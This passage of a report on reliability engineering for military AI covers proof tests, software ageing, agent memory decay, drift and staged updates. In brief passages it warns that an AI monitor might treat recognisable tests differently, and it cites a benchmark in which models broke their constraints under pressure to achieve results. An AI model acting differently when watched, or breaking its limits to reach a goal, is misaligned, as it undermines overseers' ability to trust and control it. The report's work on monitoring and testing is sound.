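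Much of this remains at the planning stage in Europe. In *Software-Defined Defence*, Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) propose pilots of jamming-resistant links for 2026–2027 and validation under realistic operational conditions only for 2029–2030. They work at fortiss, a Munich research institute that offers to build such demonstrators. They argue that much of the technology already works in civilian industry, but that armed forces still have to test it against an opponent trying to break it.

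No published exercise results appear to show how long a military unit can keep its AI tools running without the cloud, or how much accuracy the tools lose. The coastal command could measure both by cutting its satellite link for a day and running its local models on recordings of vessels that the cloud models had already labelled, including fishing boats in fog.

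## How often must hidden faults be looked for?

The coastal command's local AI model may sit idle for months, because the command needs it only when the satellite link fails. If a software update breaks the model in January and the link fails in June, the command has had no working backup for five months without knowing it. Staff would notice a similar fault in the main model within minutes, because they use it all day. Engineers look for hidden faults with proof tests, in which they run an idle component on a set date to check that it works.

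### The chance that an idle component is dead

Suppose hidden faults arise at a steady rate of λ per hour, and a perfect proof test every T hours finds and repairs them. The component works just after a test. After t hours, the chance that it has failed is about λt, as long as that number is small. The chance climbs in a straight line from zero to λT just before the next test, so its average is

λT/2

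Lundteigen and Rausand, of the Norwegian university NTNU, derive this result in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*. If a component has a fault rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one fault in 11 years, and is tested yearly, the probability that it will not work when needed is 0.044, or about 1 in 23. Monthly tests reduce this to 0.0037, or about 1 in 270.

When a yearly test finds a fault, the component has been dead for six months on average. Skipping every second test doubles the test interval T, and with it the chance that the component is dead. Yearly tests are still tempting to cancel, because about 11 of every 12 find nothing.

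### Testing a pair

A second component helps if either can do the job alone. If their faults are independent, the probability that both have failed after t hours is (λt)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. Multiplying the two components' separate averages gives only (λT)²/4, which is too low because their probabilities of having failed rise together over the interval.

If a share β of faults strikes both components together, as in the beta-factor model, the average chance that both are dead is about

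(1 − β)²(λT)²/3 + βλT/2

The table uses λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour and β = 0.05.

| Proof tests | One component | Pair, separate faults | Pair, shared faults | Pair, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.044 | 0.0023 | 0.0022 | 0.0045 |
| Monthly | 0.0037 | 0.00002 | 0.00018 | 0.0002 |

With yearly tests, separate and shared faults contribute about equally to the total. Testing monthly instead cuts the contribution from separate faults 144-fold but that from shared faults only 12-fold, so shared faults then account for 92 per cent of the total. A command that already tests monthly therefore gains more from making its two components less alike than from buying a third.

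Staff can also stagger the tests, checking one component in January and the other in July. This lowers the separate-fault term from (λT)²/3 to 5(λT)²/24. It also halves the shared-fault term if staff who find one component dead immediately check the other. The total for yearly tests falls from 0.0045 to about 0.0025, with almost no extra work.

Tests can also be too frequent, because a component may be unavailable during its own test. If each test takes m hours, a single component is dead or under test for an average share of time of about

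λT/2 + m/T

Total unavailability is smallest when T = √(2m/λ). For a one-hour test and the same λ, the best interval is about 447 hours, or 19 days. A one-hour test every day would make the component unavailable 4 per cent of the time, about the same as testing it once a year. Planned downtime is less dangerous, though, because staff can choose a quiet hour and have a replacement ready.

Repairs need the same care because they can also make a pair unavailable. In an example by Lundteigen and Rausand, the probability that hidden faults have disabled both components is about 0.00003. Switching off both components for a month whenever either needs repair adds about 0.0015 to the probability that the pair is unavailable, but switching off only the broken one adds about 0.00004.

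### Faults that the test misses

These figures assume that a test finds every fault. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* gives several reasons why real tests fall short of this. The procedure may be poor, and the test itself may introduce a fault. Testing under realistic conditions may also be too dangerous, such as lighting a fire on an offshore platform to check its fire detectors. The PDS reliability method, which Lundteigen summarises, has a separate term for failures that only a real emergency can reveal.

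Suppose a test can detect a share c of faults, and the rest stay hidden until someone replaces the component after L hours. The average chance that it is dead becomes about

cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2

If monthly tests detect 90 per cent of faults and the component stays in service for ten years, the result is 0.047, slightly worse than with a perfect test once a year. Nearly all of that 0.047 comes from faults the test cannot detect, so testing every week would barely help. The command would do better to make the test more realistic or replace the component sooner.

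### How airlines gave up fixed overhauls

Airlines once took much of their equipment apart at fixed ages because they assumed it became less reliable with age. In *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*, Nowlan and Heap (1978) tested that assumption against years of United Airlines data. They found that 89 per cent of the component types studied showed neither a steep rise in failures after a certain age nor a steady decline in reliability. Another 5 per cent became gradually more likely to fail. Only 6 per cent showed clear wear-out, which is typical of simple parts such as tyres and brake pads.

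Other studies found a similar pattern. Reliabilityweb's *US Navy Analysis of Submarine Maintenance Data* reports that only 3 to 4 per cent of equipment in the United study, a 1973 study and a US Navy programme followed the classic "bathtub curve", in which failures are common early on, rare in the middle and common again as equipment wears out.

Overhauls can make equipment less reliable, because many complex items are most likely to fail just after installation. They can also cost more than they save. For one Boeing 737 engine, Nowlan and Heap calculated that an overhaul every 2,000 hours would prevent about 136 failures per million hours of operation but send 166 more engines to the workshop, since many healthy engines would also be overhauled.

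Reliability-centred maintenance replaces the fixed overhaul with a question about each item: what happens if it fails, and would the crew notice? Mechanics then have four kinds of task:

- inspect an item for early signs of failure, such as a crack;
- overhaul it at a set age;
- discard it at a set age;
- test a hidden function to find out whether it has already failed.

Inspection is the first choice because each part can then stay in service until it shows signs of trouble. Age limits make sense only if there is evidence that parts fail more often as they age. The fourth task is for hidden functions that none of the others can protect. For example, airlines test engine fire warnings before every flight. Nowlan and Heap write that if safety is not at stake, planners often aim for a hidden function to be available 95 per cent of the time. With a failure rate of λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour, a test every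 14 months would achieve that.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

Software may need an age limit even though its code does not wear out. A running program can fill its memory, exhaust a counter or accumulate small rounding errors. Engineers call this software ageing.

On 25 February 1991, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US government's audit office, traces the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted tenths of a second from its last restart. When it converted the count into seconds with 24 bits of precision, it lost about a ten-millionth of a second for each tenth counted. The radar searched for the missile only in a small area where the computer predicted it would be next, and the growing clock error moved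 that area away from the missile.

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the search area (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a Patriot battery had run continuously for about 20 hours, the incoming missile fell outside its search area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. A proof test soon after a restart would have found nothing wrong, so tests of such a system must also cover long periods of operation.

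The Army had designed Patriot to move often and run for only a few hours in one place, but in the Gulf the batteries stayed in place. On 11 February the Army received Israeli data that showed the shift after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for that long, and they did not calculate when the error would become disabling. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

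Restarting the computer reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds. A restart every eight hours would have limited the shift to 55 metres and put the battery out of action for at most 0.3 per cent of the time. The crews did not know how often to restart, but the Army could have worked this out from the Israeli data.

### The Boeing 787 restart order

Redundant units can also fail together because they have been running for the same length of time. The Boeing 787 has four main generator control units, one for each generator on its engines. In laboratory tests, Boeing found that a counter inside each unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and make the unit shut down. If all four units had been switched on at the same time, the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power at once, even in flight. The 248-day limit suggests that the counter counts hundredths of a second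 and overflows at 2³¹, since 2³¹/100 seconds is 248.6 days.

The Federal Aviation Administration ordered airlines to switch off each aircraft's electrical power at least every 120 days, according to the Federal Register (2015). At this interval, an airline could miss one restart and still have eight days left. The task took about an hour and cost an estimated $85 per aircraft. The restarts were a temporary measure, and FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced them with a requirement to install new software.

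### Restarting software before it fails

Software rejuvenation means restarting a program to clear its accumulated errors before they cause a failure. Researchers have studied software ageing and rejuvenation for nearly 30 years, and *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) lists evidence of ageing in web servers, databases and Android phones.

The software that runs language models ages too. For *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) ran the same model in six configurations for 36 hours each. In every configuration, the program gradually took up more memory and did not release it. The four main combinations of software leaked between 1.8 and 157 kilobytes an hour. At the highest of these rates, the program would take about nine months to leak a gigabyte, so this leak alone would not justify frequent restarts.

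Users would have noticed nothing, because response times barely changed. One configuration leaked memory faster under a light load than under a heavy one (103 against 31 kilobytes an hour), so an almost idle backup can age too. The exact rates are uncertain because Cotroneo and Cukic ran each configuration only once.

Programs written by AI may need closer monitoring. Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025), in *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, found signs of software ageing in all four AI-written applications they tested.

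Operators can restart a system on a timetable or when a measurement, such as memory use, passes a set limit. Reliability-centred maintenance favours measurement, but the Patriot crews had no display of the clock error, so only a timetable would have helped them.

Redundant components should restart at different times. Suppose the coastal command restarts one of its three fusion components every eight hours, so that each restarts once a day. Two are always running, and no two have been running for equally long. If staff forget the restarts and each component has a counter that overflows after 30 days, the first component stops eight hours before the second, which gives staff time to react. If all three had started at the same time, they would fail simultaneously, as the 787's control units could have done.

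Staggering the restarts has a small drawback. While one component restarts, the other two must agree before the group can act, so a failure to act is more likely for those few minutes. Staff should save the component's logs before each restart, because restarting can erase the evidence they need to correct the underlying fault.

### Hidden faults in AI components

Proof tests and scheduled restarts are established practice for aircraft, industrial safety equipment and servers. Applying them to AI fallbacks, monitors and memory is mostly a proposal.

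| Hidden fault | Why nobody notices | How to expose or clear it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fallback model cannot take over | The main model does all the work | Scheduled switches to the fallback | Established for emergency equipment, proposed for AI |
| The monitor cannot raise an alarm | Silence normally means that there is no danger | A simulated radar track that should trigger it | Established for fire warnings, proposed for AI |
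| An agent's memory has lost or confused facts | Its replies still read well | Questions with known answers | Used in experiments, proposed for service |
| An agent's memory has gradually become misleading | Each change is small | Timed resets from original records | Proposed |

An unused fallback model probably needs more frequent tests than a valve does, because the software around it keeps changing. Suppose updates, expired passwords and altered connections break it twice a year. With yearly tests, λT is too large for the shortcut λT/2, so the average fraction of time the fallback is broken has to be calculated exactly, as 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT). This gives 57 per cent for yearly tests, 8 per cent for monthly tests, 2 per cent for weekly tests and 0.3 per cent for daily tests. The assumed rate is only an illustration, so a command would have to record how often its own tests fail to estimate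 its own rate.

A daily test can be as simple as one automatic question, but it would not show whether the fallback can handle a full day's work or whether staff know how to switch to it. If the daily test detects 80 per cent of faults and a monthly exercise finds the rest, the fallback is out of action about 2 per cent of the time, which is about the same as with a full exercise every week but with far less disruption.

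Silence from a monitor can mean that nothing is wrong or that the monitor is broken. To tell the difference, the coastal command could insert a simulated boat into the radar data and check that the alarm reaches the commander's console. The signal should enter as close to the radar as possible, because a test that starts inside the monitor's software would miss a broken cable. The order gateway must have a list of the simulated tracks so that it can block any order to fire at them. The monitor must not have access to this list, since an AI monitor might treat recognisable tests differently.

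One successful alarm shows that the monitor works at all, but is little evidence of how often it misses real boats. To support a miss rate below 1 per cent, the monitor would have to pass roughly 300 varied tests without a miss, which would take ten months at one test a day. The result would hold only if the monitor and its surroundings had not changed during that time.

### Testing and resetting an agent's memory

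*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents' memory deteriorates by testing ten memory systems over 50 sessions of conversation. One system kept all the original text and looked up relevant passages when needed. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, its accuracy on facts that had never changed fell by 37 percentage points between the 8th and 50th sessions, because similar entries crowded out the right one. Another system, which kept rewriting a summary, had lost 56 per cent of the facts by the end.

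The replies gave little sign of this fault. In tests with an older model, the instructions discouraged the agent from declining to answer. It rarely declined, and it increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. In the coastal command, a planner with this fault might confidently give the first patrol boat's radio channel when someone asked for the second's.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that detecting such faults requires asking about what the agent should still know. They also found that agents did worse on tasks that depended on a remembered fact than on direct questions about it. The command should therefore ask the planner to draft a message to the second boat, then check which channel the planner uses.

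Repeated rewriting can also turn useful memories into harmful ones. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) let agents manage their own notes while they worked through a long series of puzzles. The table shows the share of puzzles that each of two models solved.

| Model | Without memory | With memory, at its best | With memory, after 400 steps |
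|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |

Like tyres, and unlike most aircraft components, the agents perform worse with use, so an age limit can help. The right limit differs between models. GPT-5.5 gained so little from its memory that frequent resets would barely reduce its performance, but Claude Sonnet 5 would lose up to 18 percentage points if it were reset before its notes became useful.

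A reset can keep the information if it rebuilds the memory from the original records. In another experiment, GPT-5.4 began with 19 puzzles it could solve without memory. After repeatedly rewriting its notes one puzzle at a time, it solved only about half of them, even though it had the correct solutions while writing. When it summarised all the solutions in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the original records. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that an agent should not search an ever-growing set of records, so a small working memory, rebuilt from the originals at intervals, may be a reasonable compromise. Neither group tested timed resets as a safeguard.

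It would be better to reset a memory when a measurement showed that it was failing, but a reliable warning sign may be hard to find. *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026) reports that a measure based on how similar the stored entries are does not predict collapse, and that agents with frozen memories stay consistent. Bad rewrites are also difficult to undo, since few of the systems surveyed in *Always-On Agents* (2026) can return to an earlier version of their memory.

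The coastal command could rebuild its planner's memory every night from the day's original reports while a second planner stays on duty. The first planner would have to complete 20 short tasks with known answers before it returned to work. Staff would keep the previous memory in case the new one did worse. The number of missiles fired and other facts that must not change would stay in an ordinary database. But if an opponent has planted a false report among the originals, the rebuilt memory will contain it again.

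## How should an AI component be updated, retested and retired in service?

Rebuilding the planner's memory every night removes errors the planner has accumulated, but it does not help with changes outside the planner. For example, fishermen may buy a new type of boat, or an opponent may repaint missile craft to look like fishing boats. Suppliers also replace their models every few months, and a new model can be worse than the old one at a particular task.

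### Drift, and updates that make things worse

Drift is a gradual mismatch between the conditions an AI component was trained or tested on and those it now meets. Yao, Choi and colleagues measured its effect in *Wild-Time* (2022), using dated records for tasks such as classifying news articles. On average, models did about 20 per cent worse on records from later periods than on unseen records from the same period as their training data. According to *Drift Happens* (2026), the features that make a model accurate within its training period are the first to lose their value. A model chosen because it scored best on last year's data may therefore lose accuracy fastest.

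A model's score can fall because the model has failed to adapt or because the data has become harder, and *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) points out that the usual measures cannot distinguish the two. If missile craft come to look more like fishing boats, a freshly trained model will also make more mistakes, and the command may need a better sensor more than a new model.

Replacing the model can cause a much larger and more sudden change. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) asked language models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, a task similar to sorting intelligence reports. They kept the instructions fixed and changed only the model. With one set of instructions, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut the share of grades that matched human ones from 56 to 36 per cent, but with another set it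 raised the share from 39 to 45 per cent. An update to a small Qwen model cut the share from 48 to 15 per cent, and the next update raised it to 56 per cent.

An update that improves a model's average performance can still break answers that used to be right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal, while its successor chose the howler monkey. Sheng and Lu looked for signals that could flag such cases, so that a system could send them back to the old model. The new model's confidence was the best signal on multiple-choice questions, but no signal worked best for every task and every update. Their method also needs access to the model's internal values, which suppliers of closed models do not expose.

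### Why test evidence expires

Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 testing practices from 26 public documents, mostly American, British and NATO. They found that established practice treats a test result as valid until someone declares a change to the system. An agent with a memory can change without anyone declaring it. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of the sea across several watches. It passes its own guesses along with its observations to the next officer, who cannot tell them apart. The software version is still the same, so nothing triggers a new test.

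They conclude that the decision to field an agent has to be renewed throughout its service, using evidence from the work it does. Some of this evidence can come from behavioural monitoring, which tracks things like which tools the agent uses and in what order. Testers first run the same task many times, starting from the same memory, to learn how much the agent's behaviour normally varies. An alarm then sounds when its behaviour in service moves outside that range.

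Simple spot checks can do the same for the coastal command's fusion component. Suppose it labels 200 vessels a day with an error rate of 1 per cent, and staff check 20 of the labels each day. They would expect to find 1.4 errors a week. If they raise an alarm at five errors in a week, they would have a false alarm in about one week in 70. If drift pushes the error rate up to 5 per cent, they would expect seven errors a week and raise the alarm in about five weeks out of six. By the end of the first such week, the component would have mislabelled about 70 vessels. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) argues for this reason that buyers of drift detectors for drones should compare their speed as well as their accuracy.

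Richard and colleagues also suggest keeping a frozen twin, a copy of the agent exactly as the testers approved it. Staff periodically give the twin and the fielded agent the same live requests. If their answers differ by more than the normal variation, the fielded agent's memory is the likely cause. If both start making the same mistakes, the conditions they work in have probably changed.

After a legitimate change, staff need to re-baseline the system, which means measuring it again so that they can compare later behaviour with a current reference. However, re-baselining can hide slow decline. Suppose the error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month and the alarm sounds when it is one point above the baseline. If staff reset the baseline every month, the alarm will never sound, even though the error rate will be 2.4 points higher after a year. The command should therefore keep the original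 reference as well.

Goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the objective it was given, is harder to detect. A planner may move the harbour entrance down its list of priorities because new intelligence justifies the change, or because the planner has misread the commander's intent. Richard and colleagues note that the output looks the same in both cases and that testers have no accepted measure for telling them apart. The coastal command could give the planner the same ten recorded situations each week, with the same written priorities, and investigate any change in its ranking. Switching to a newer model would not reliably fix the problem. In one benchmark that Richard and colleagues cite, many leading models broke their constraints under pressure to achieve a result, and later generations were not consistently safer.

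Some uncertainty will remain after all this testing. Richard and colleagues propose managing it by giving each piece of evidence an expiry condition and a named owner. For the coastal command, the list might include these entries:

| Claim | The evidence expires when | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The fusion component mislabels fewer than 1 in 100 vessels | 90 days pass, the fishing season changes or someone replaces a sensor | Sensor officer |
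| The planner always consults the no-strike list | Its model, instructions or tools change | Operations officer |
| The old planner can take over again within two minutes | 30 days pass without a rehearsal | Watch commander |

When the evidence for using a component in a task expires, the owner must either renew the evidence or withdraw the component from that task. An expired test result is easy to ignore if there is no named owner.

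The Pentagon's AI office had already endorsed part of this approach. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) calls for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and whenever unexpected risks appear. Each programme sets the intervals and decides who is responsible.

Richard and colleagues based their argument on documents and about a dozen interviews, and most of the remedies remain untested in command systems. They do not specify how large a change in behaviour should trigger a retest or a withdrawal.

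### Between the drop in performance and the repair

After a fault is detected, retraining and retesting the model can take weeks. SERC, a network of university researchers, says that academic work and defence guidance have largely neglected this delay. Its *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology (FAIREST)* (2026) summarises a Pentagon-funded study of the delay, led by Emma Meno at Virginia Tech.

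FAIREST divides the interval into things testers can check before the system enters service: whether the system can detect a drop in its performance, whether anyone can find the cause, whether a response has been prepared, whether the operators know how to carry it out, and whether someone retests the system afterwards. The project's technical report, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI) Resilience Through Evaluation of Systems and Technology* (2025), describes a simulation in which several agents crossed a minefield in reduced visibility. They met fewer mines with a FAIREST-based response than with the degraded model alone. This shows that a prepared response can help, but a simulation cannot establish how much it would help in combat. The project left the performance thresholds for a given model to future work.

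Suppose a new design of fishing boat has raised the fusion component's error rate to 5 per cent, or ten errors a day, and repairing the component takes six weeks. It would mislabel another 420 vessels in that time. If the new boats cause eight of the ten daily errors, the command could label every boat of that design "unknown" and have staff identify it by hand. That would leave two errors a day, or 84 over the six weeks. If 16 such boats appear each day and each takes two minutes to identify, staff would spend about an extra half an hour a day on them.

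### A step-by-step update procedure

Staged release is ordinary practice for large software services. A command system could use the following version of it:

1. Staff freeze the current configuration. They record the exact model, instructions, tools, permissions and memory, so that they can restore all of them together.
2. They run regression tests, which repeat old tasks to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The tasks should come from the command's own missions.
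3. The new version runs beside the old one without authority. It receives the same live requests, but its answers go to a log that the commander does not see.
4. The new version takes over at a few nodes while the rest keep the old one. Richard and colleagues call this kind of gradual introduction staged fielding.
5. If a limit set in advance is broken, staff roll back to the frozen configuration. Nobody should have to argue about the limit during an emergency.
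6. Once the new version has proved itself, staff retire the old one. They cancel its passwords and connections, and archive a copy with its logs for investigators.

The regression tests in step 2 should compare the versions case by case. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded cases the new version corrects 40 of the old one's errors but introduces 25 new ones. This is a net gain of 15 cases, or 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. The standard error of the difference is about √(40 + 25), or 8 cases, so the gain is less than two standard errors and could be due to chance. Someone should also read all 25 new errors. If five of them are fishing boats labelled as missile craft, the higher accuracy is a poor reason to accept the update.

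The background trial in step 3 cannot show how people will react to the new answers. It also works less well for an agent that sends messages or changes records, because its actions must be simulated and it never encounters their real consequences.

Rolling back is harder for an agent than for ordinary software. The new planner may have rewritten the agent's memory in a way that misleads the old planner, so staff must also restore the old memory and then add whatever has happened since. The old model must also still be available, and if it runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier may already have switched it off.

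Operators may also need to retire a component without replacing it. If the evidence supporting its use has expired and nobody can renew it, or its supplier no longer fixes its flaws, a manual procedure may be safer. An old version left connected in case it is needed is unmaintained, and an intruder could use it to get in.

### How many error-free trials are enough?

The rule that about 300 error-free cases support an error rate below 1 per cent comes from a short calculation. If a component errs with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent cases without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below p, testers need enough cases to make that chance 5 per cent or less:

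(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The table assumes that the new version receives 200 cases a day and that someone checks every answer.

| Claimed error rate | Cases needed with no errors | Days needed | Cases needed with one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 | About 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 | About 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 | About 47,000 |

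The result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If 1 vessel in 100 arrives in thick fog, 300 ordinary cases will include about three foggy ones, far too few to judge performance in fog. A separate fog test needs another 300 cases, which would take 150 days to collect at two a day. Using recordings of earlier fogs would be much quicker.

Frequent updates weaken the test further. A model that errs 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 test cases without an error. If the command tests 12 such models in a year, the chance that at least one passes by luck is nearly half.

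The same formula gives the length of a limited release. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 cases, the new version must handle about 3,000 cases. This takes 15 days at one node, or three days at five nodes.

### Updates that caused failures

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update contained a rule that used 21 pieces of information, but the software on each machine supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing one from memory it should not have used, and Windows crashed. Earlier tests had passed because the rules in them accepted any value for the 21st piece.

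CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start, and people had to repair them by hand. The company released new versions of its main program in stages, but it sent this kind of file, which it classed as content, to every customer at once. If it had first sent the file to 1 per cent of the machines and waited two hours, about 85,000 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since started releasing such files in stages.

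AI components have equivalents of a content file, such as a model's instructions or the list of tools it may use. Yu and colleagues' results suggest that the fit between a model and its instructions can matter as much as the choice of model, so changed instructions should go through the same stages as a changed model.

The Airbus A320 recall of November 2025 shows the value of keeping an old software version. On 30 October, a JetBlue A320 briefly pitched down without a command from its pilots. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On 28 November, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency order covering computers with software version L104, and the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a matching one. Airlines had to return to an earlier version, L103+, before carrying passengers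 again. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, but by 1 December Airbus said fewer than 100 still needed the work. Reverting usually took a few hours per aircraft, whereas writing and certifying new software would have grounded the fleet for much longer.

### The cost of waiting

A slow update procedure leaves systems exposed to known flaws. In December 2021 the Apache Software Foundation released an emergency fix for a critical flaw in Log4j, free software that a vast number of programs use to record events. An attacker could take over a machine by getting it to record a specially worded message. Alibaba's cloud security team had reported the flaw to Apache in late November. Details spread online as the fix came out, and within days attackers were scanning the internet for machines without it. Quebec's government took nearly 4,000 websites offline while it checked them for the flaw.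 The hurried first fix was incomplete, and Apache released another within days.

If an attacker has a 2 per cent chance each day of breaking into an unrepaired system, the chance of a break-in over a 15-day trial is 26 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁵). If the trial lowers the chance of a faulty update only from 5 to 1 per cent, waiting is probably a mistake, unless a faulty update would do far more harm than an intruder. Waiting is easier to justify for a machine that outsiders cannot reach. The coastal command could disconnect an exposed machine while it tested the fix, much as Quebec took its websites offline, and accept a temporary loss of function.

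The command could install urgent security fixes after a short test, because attackers may already know about the vulnerabilities being fixed. New models could go through the full procedure, since the command has managed without their improvements so far. For this to work, the supplier must deliver security fixes separately from new models.

### The 30-day requirement

In its January strategy, the Department of War (2026) tells its AI office to arrange deliveries with suppliers so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The stated reason is that military AI is a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

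There is a good case for updating models quickly. Models improve fast, so a force whose approvals take a year will face opponents with much better tools. Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests also showed that models differ in how easily hostile text can deceive them, and a new model may resist it better. The strategy also requires systems with parts the military can easily replace, which should make it easier to install a new model, restore an old one or switch suppliers.

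The case against rapid fielding is that a rushed model enters service with unknown weaknesses. Kane and Chaudhry argue that shortening evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn not to trust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law, which includes most of the steps in a careful update procedure.

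Kane and Chaudhry also write that a presidential memorandum from June mandates deployment within a month. The public text of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains no such deadline. It calls for the most advanced models "without delay", but requires rigorous testing and says that no supplier should be able to materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. That last condition is essential for a frozen configuration because an unannounced change to the model would invalidate the tests.

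A Senate bill would require large AI contractors to confirm at least every 90 days that what they have told the Pentagon is still accurate, and to report material weaknesses in a model within seven days, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These rules would help a command learn of flaws sooner, but it would still need local tests, because a supplier does not know how well its model labels fishing boats in a particular harbour.

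Taken literally, the strategy requires the military to be able to deploy a new model within 30 days. It does not require every unit to give the model authority by then, so a command could receive it on time and begin with a trial in the background. Richard and colleagues also mention change-control plans, which regulators use for medical devices. Under these plans, the supplier and the regulator agree in advance which changes may go ahead and what tests they must pass, so they don't have to negotiate each update separately.

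The strength of the evidence from a month of testing depends mainly on how many people are available to check answers. The coastal command's planner handles 6,000 requests in 30 days, enough to support a claimed error rate below 1 in 2,000. If an experienced officer needs an hour to check each answer, checking them all would take 25 officers working eight hours a day. Two officers working the same hours could check 480 answers, and if they found no errors, they could claim an error rate below about 1 in 160. That may be good enough for drafting supply requests, but it is weak evidence for ranking targets.

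## Can the safeguards themselves cause failures?

Each officer, voter and monitor that the coastal command adds to check its AI components is another part that can fail. A monitor can raise a false alarm, and an officer can approve a wrong label because the software suggested it. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether such additions make hazardous systems safer.

### Perrow's normal accidents

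The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems with both interactive complexity and tight coupling will have accidents however well people run them. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects the others, which leaves little time to intervene. The coastal command has some of both, since one wrong chart entry can mislead three machines at once, and a wrong label can become a strike proposal within seconds.

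Safeguards make a system more complex, so they can cause accidents of their own. Designers added zirconium to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as a safety feature, but in 1966 a piece of it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept much of this argument but reject its pessimism. They object that Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or loosen the links between its parts. For example, the coastal command could remove an unneeded connection or alert the commander earlier without adding a component.

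### Sagan's three ways that redundancy backfires

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that more guards could make the sites less secure and described three ways this could happen. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his description at length.

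One is that an extra component can destroy the others. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that explodes or catches fire. Suppose each engine fails with probability p, and a share c of failures brings down the aircraft whatever the other engines do. With n engines, the aircraft is lost if any engine fails in that way or if all of them simply stop:

1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ + [(1 − c)p]ⁿ

Sagan assumes that c, the share of engine failures that spread to the others, is 0.4. If each engine's probability of failure, p, is 0.01, the probability of losing the aircraft is 0.010 with one engine, 0.008 with two and 0.012 with three. In the beta-factor model, the probability of a shared failure stayed constant as components were added, but here it rises with each engine. At this failure rate, a third engine makes the aircraft safer than two only if fewer than about 1 in 100 failures spread. Boeing used an analysis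 of this kind when it chose two engines for the 777. A third fusion component may likewise harm the coastal command unless barriers stop a faulty one from, say, flooding the network that all three use.

The second danger is that people who know they have backup take less care, which Sagan calls social shirking. In his illustration, a lone guard stops an attack 75 per cent of the time, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) replied that the result depends heavily on such assumptions. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds under Sagan's rule and two of Bunn's alternatives.

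| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each addition cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

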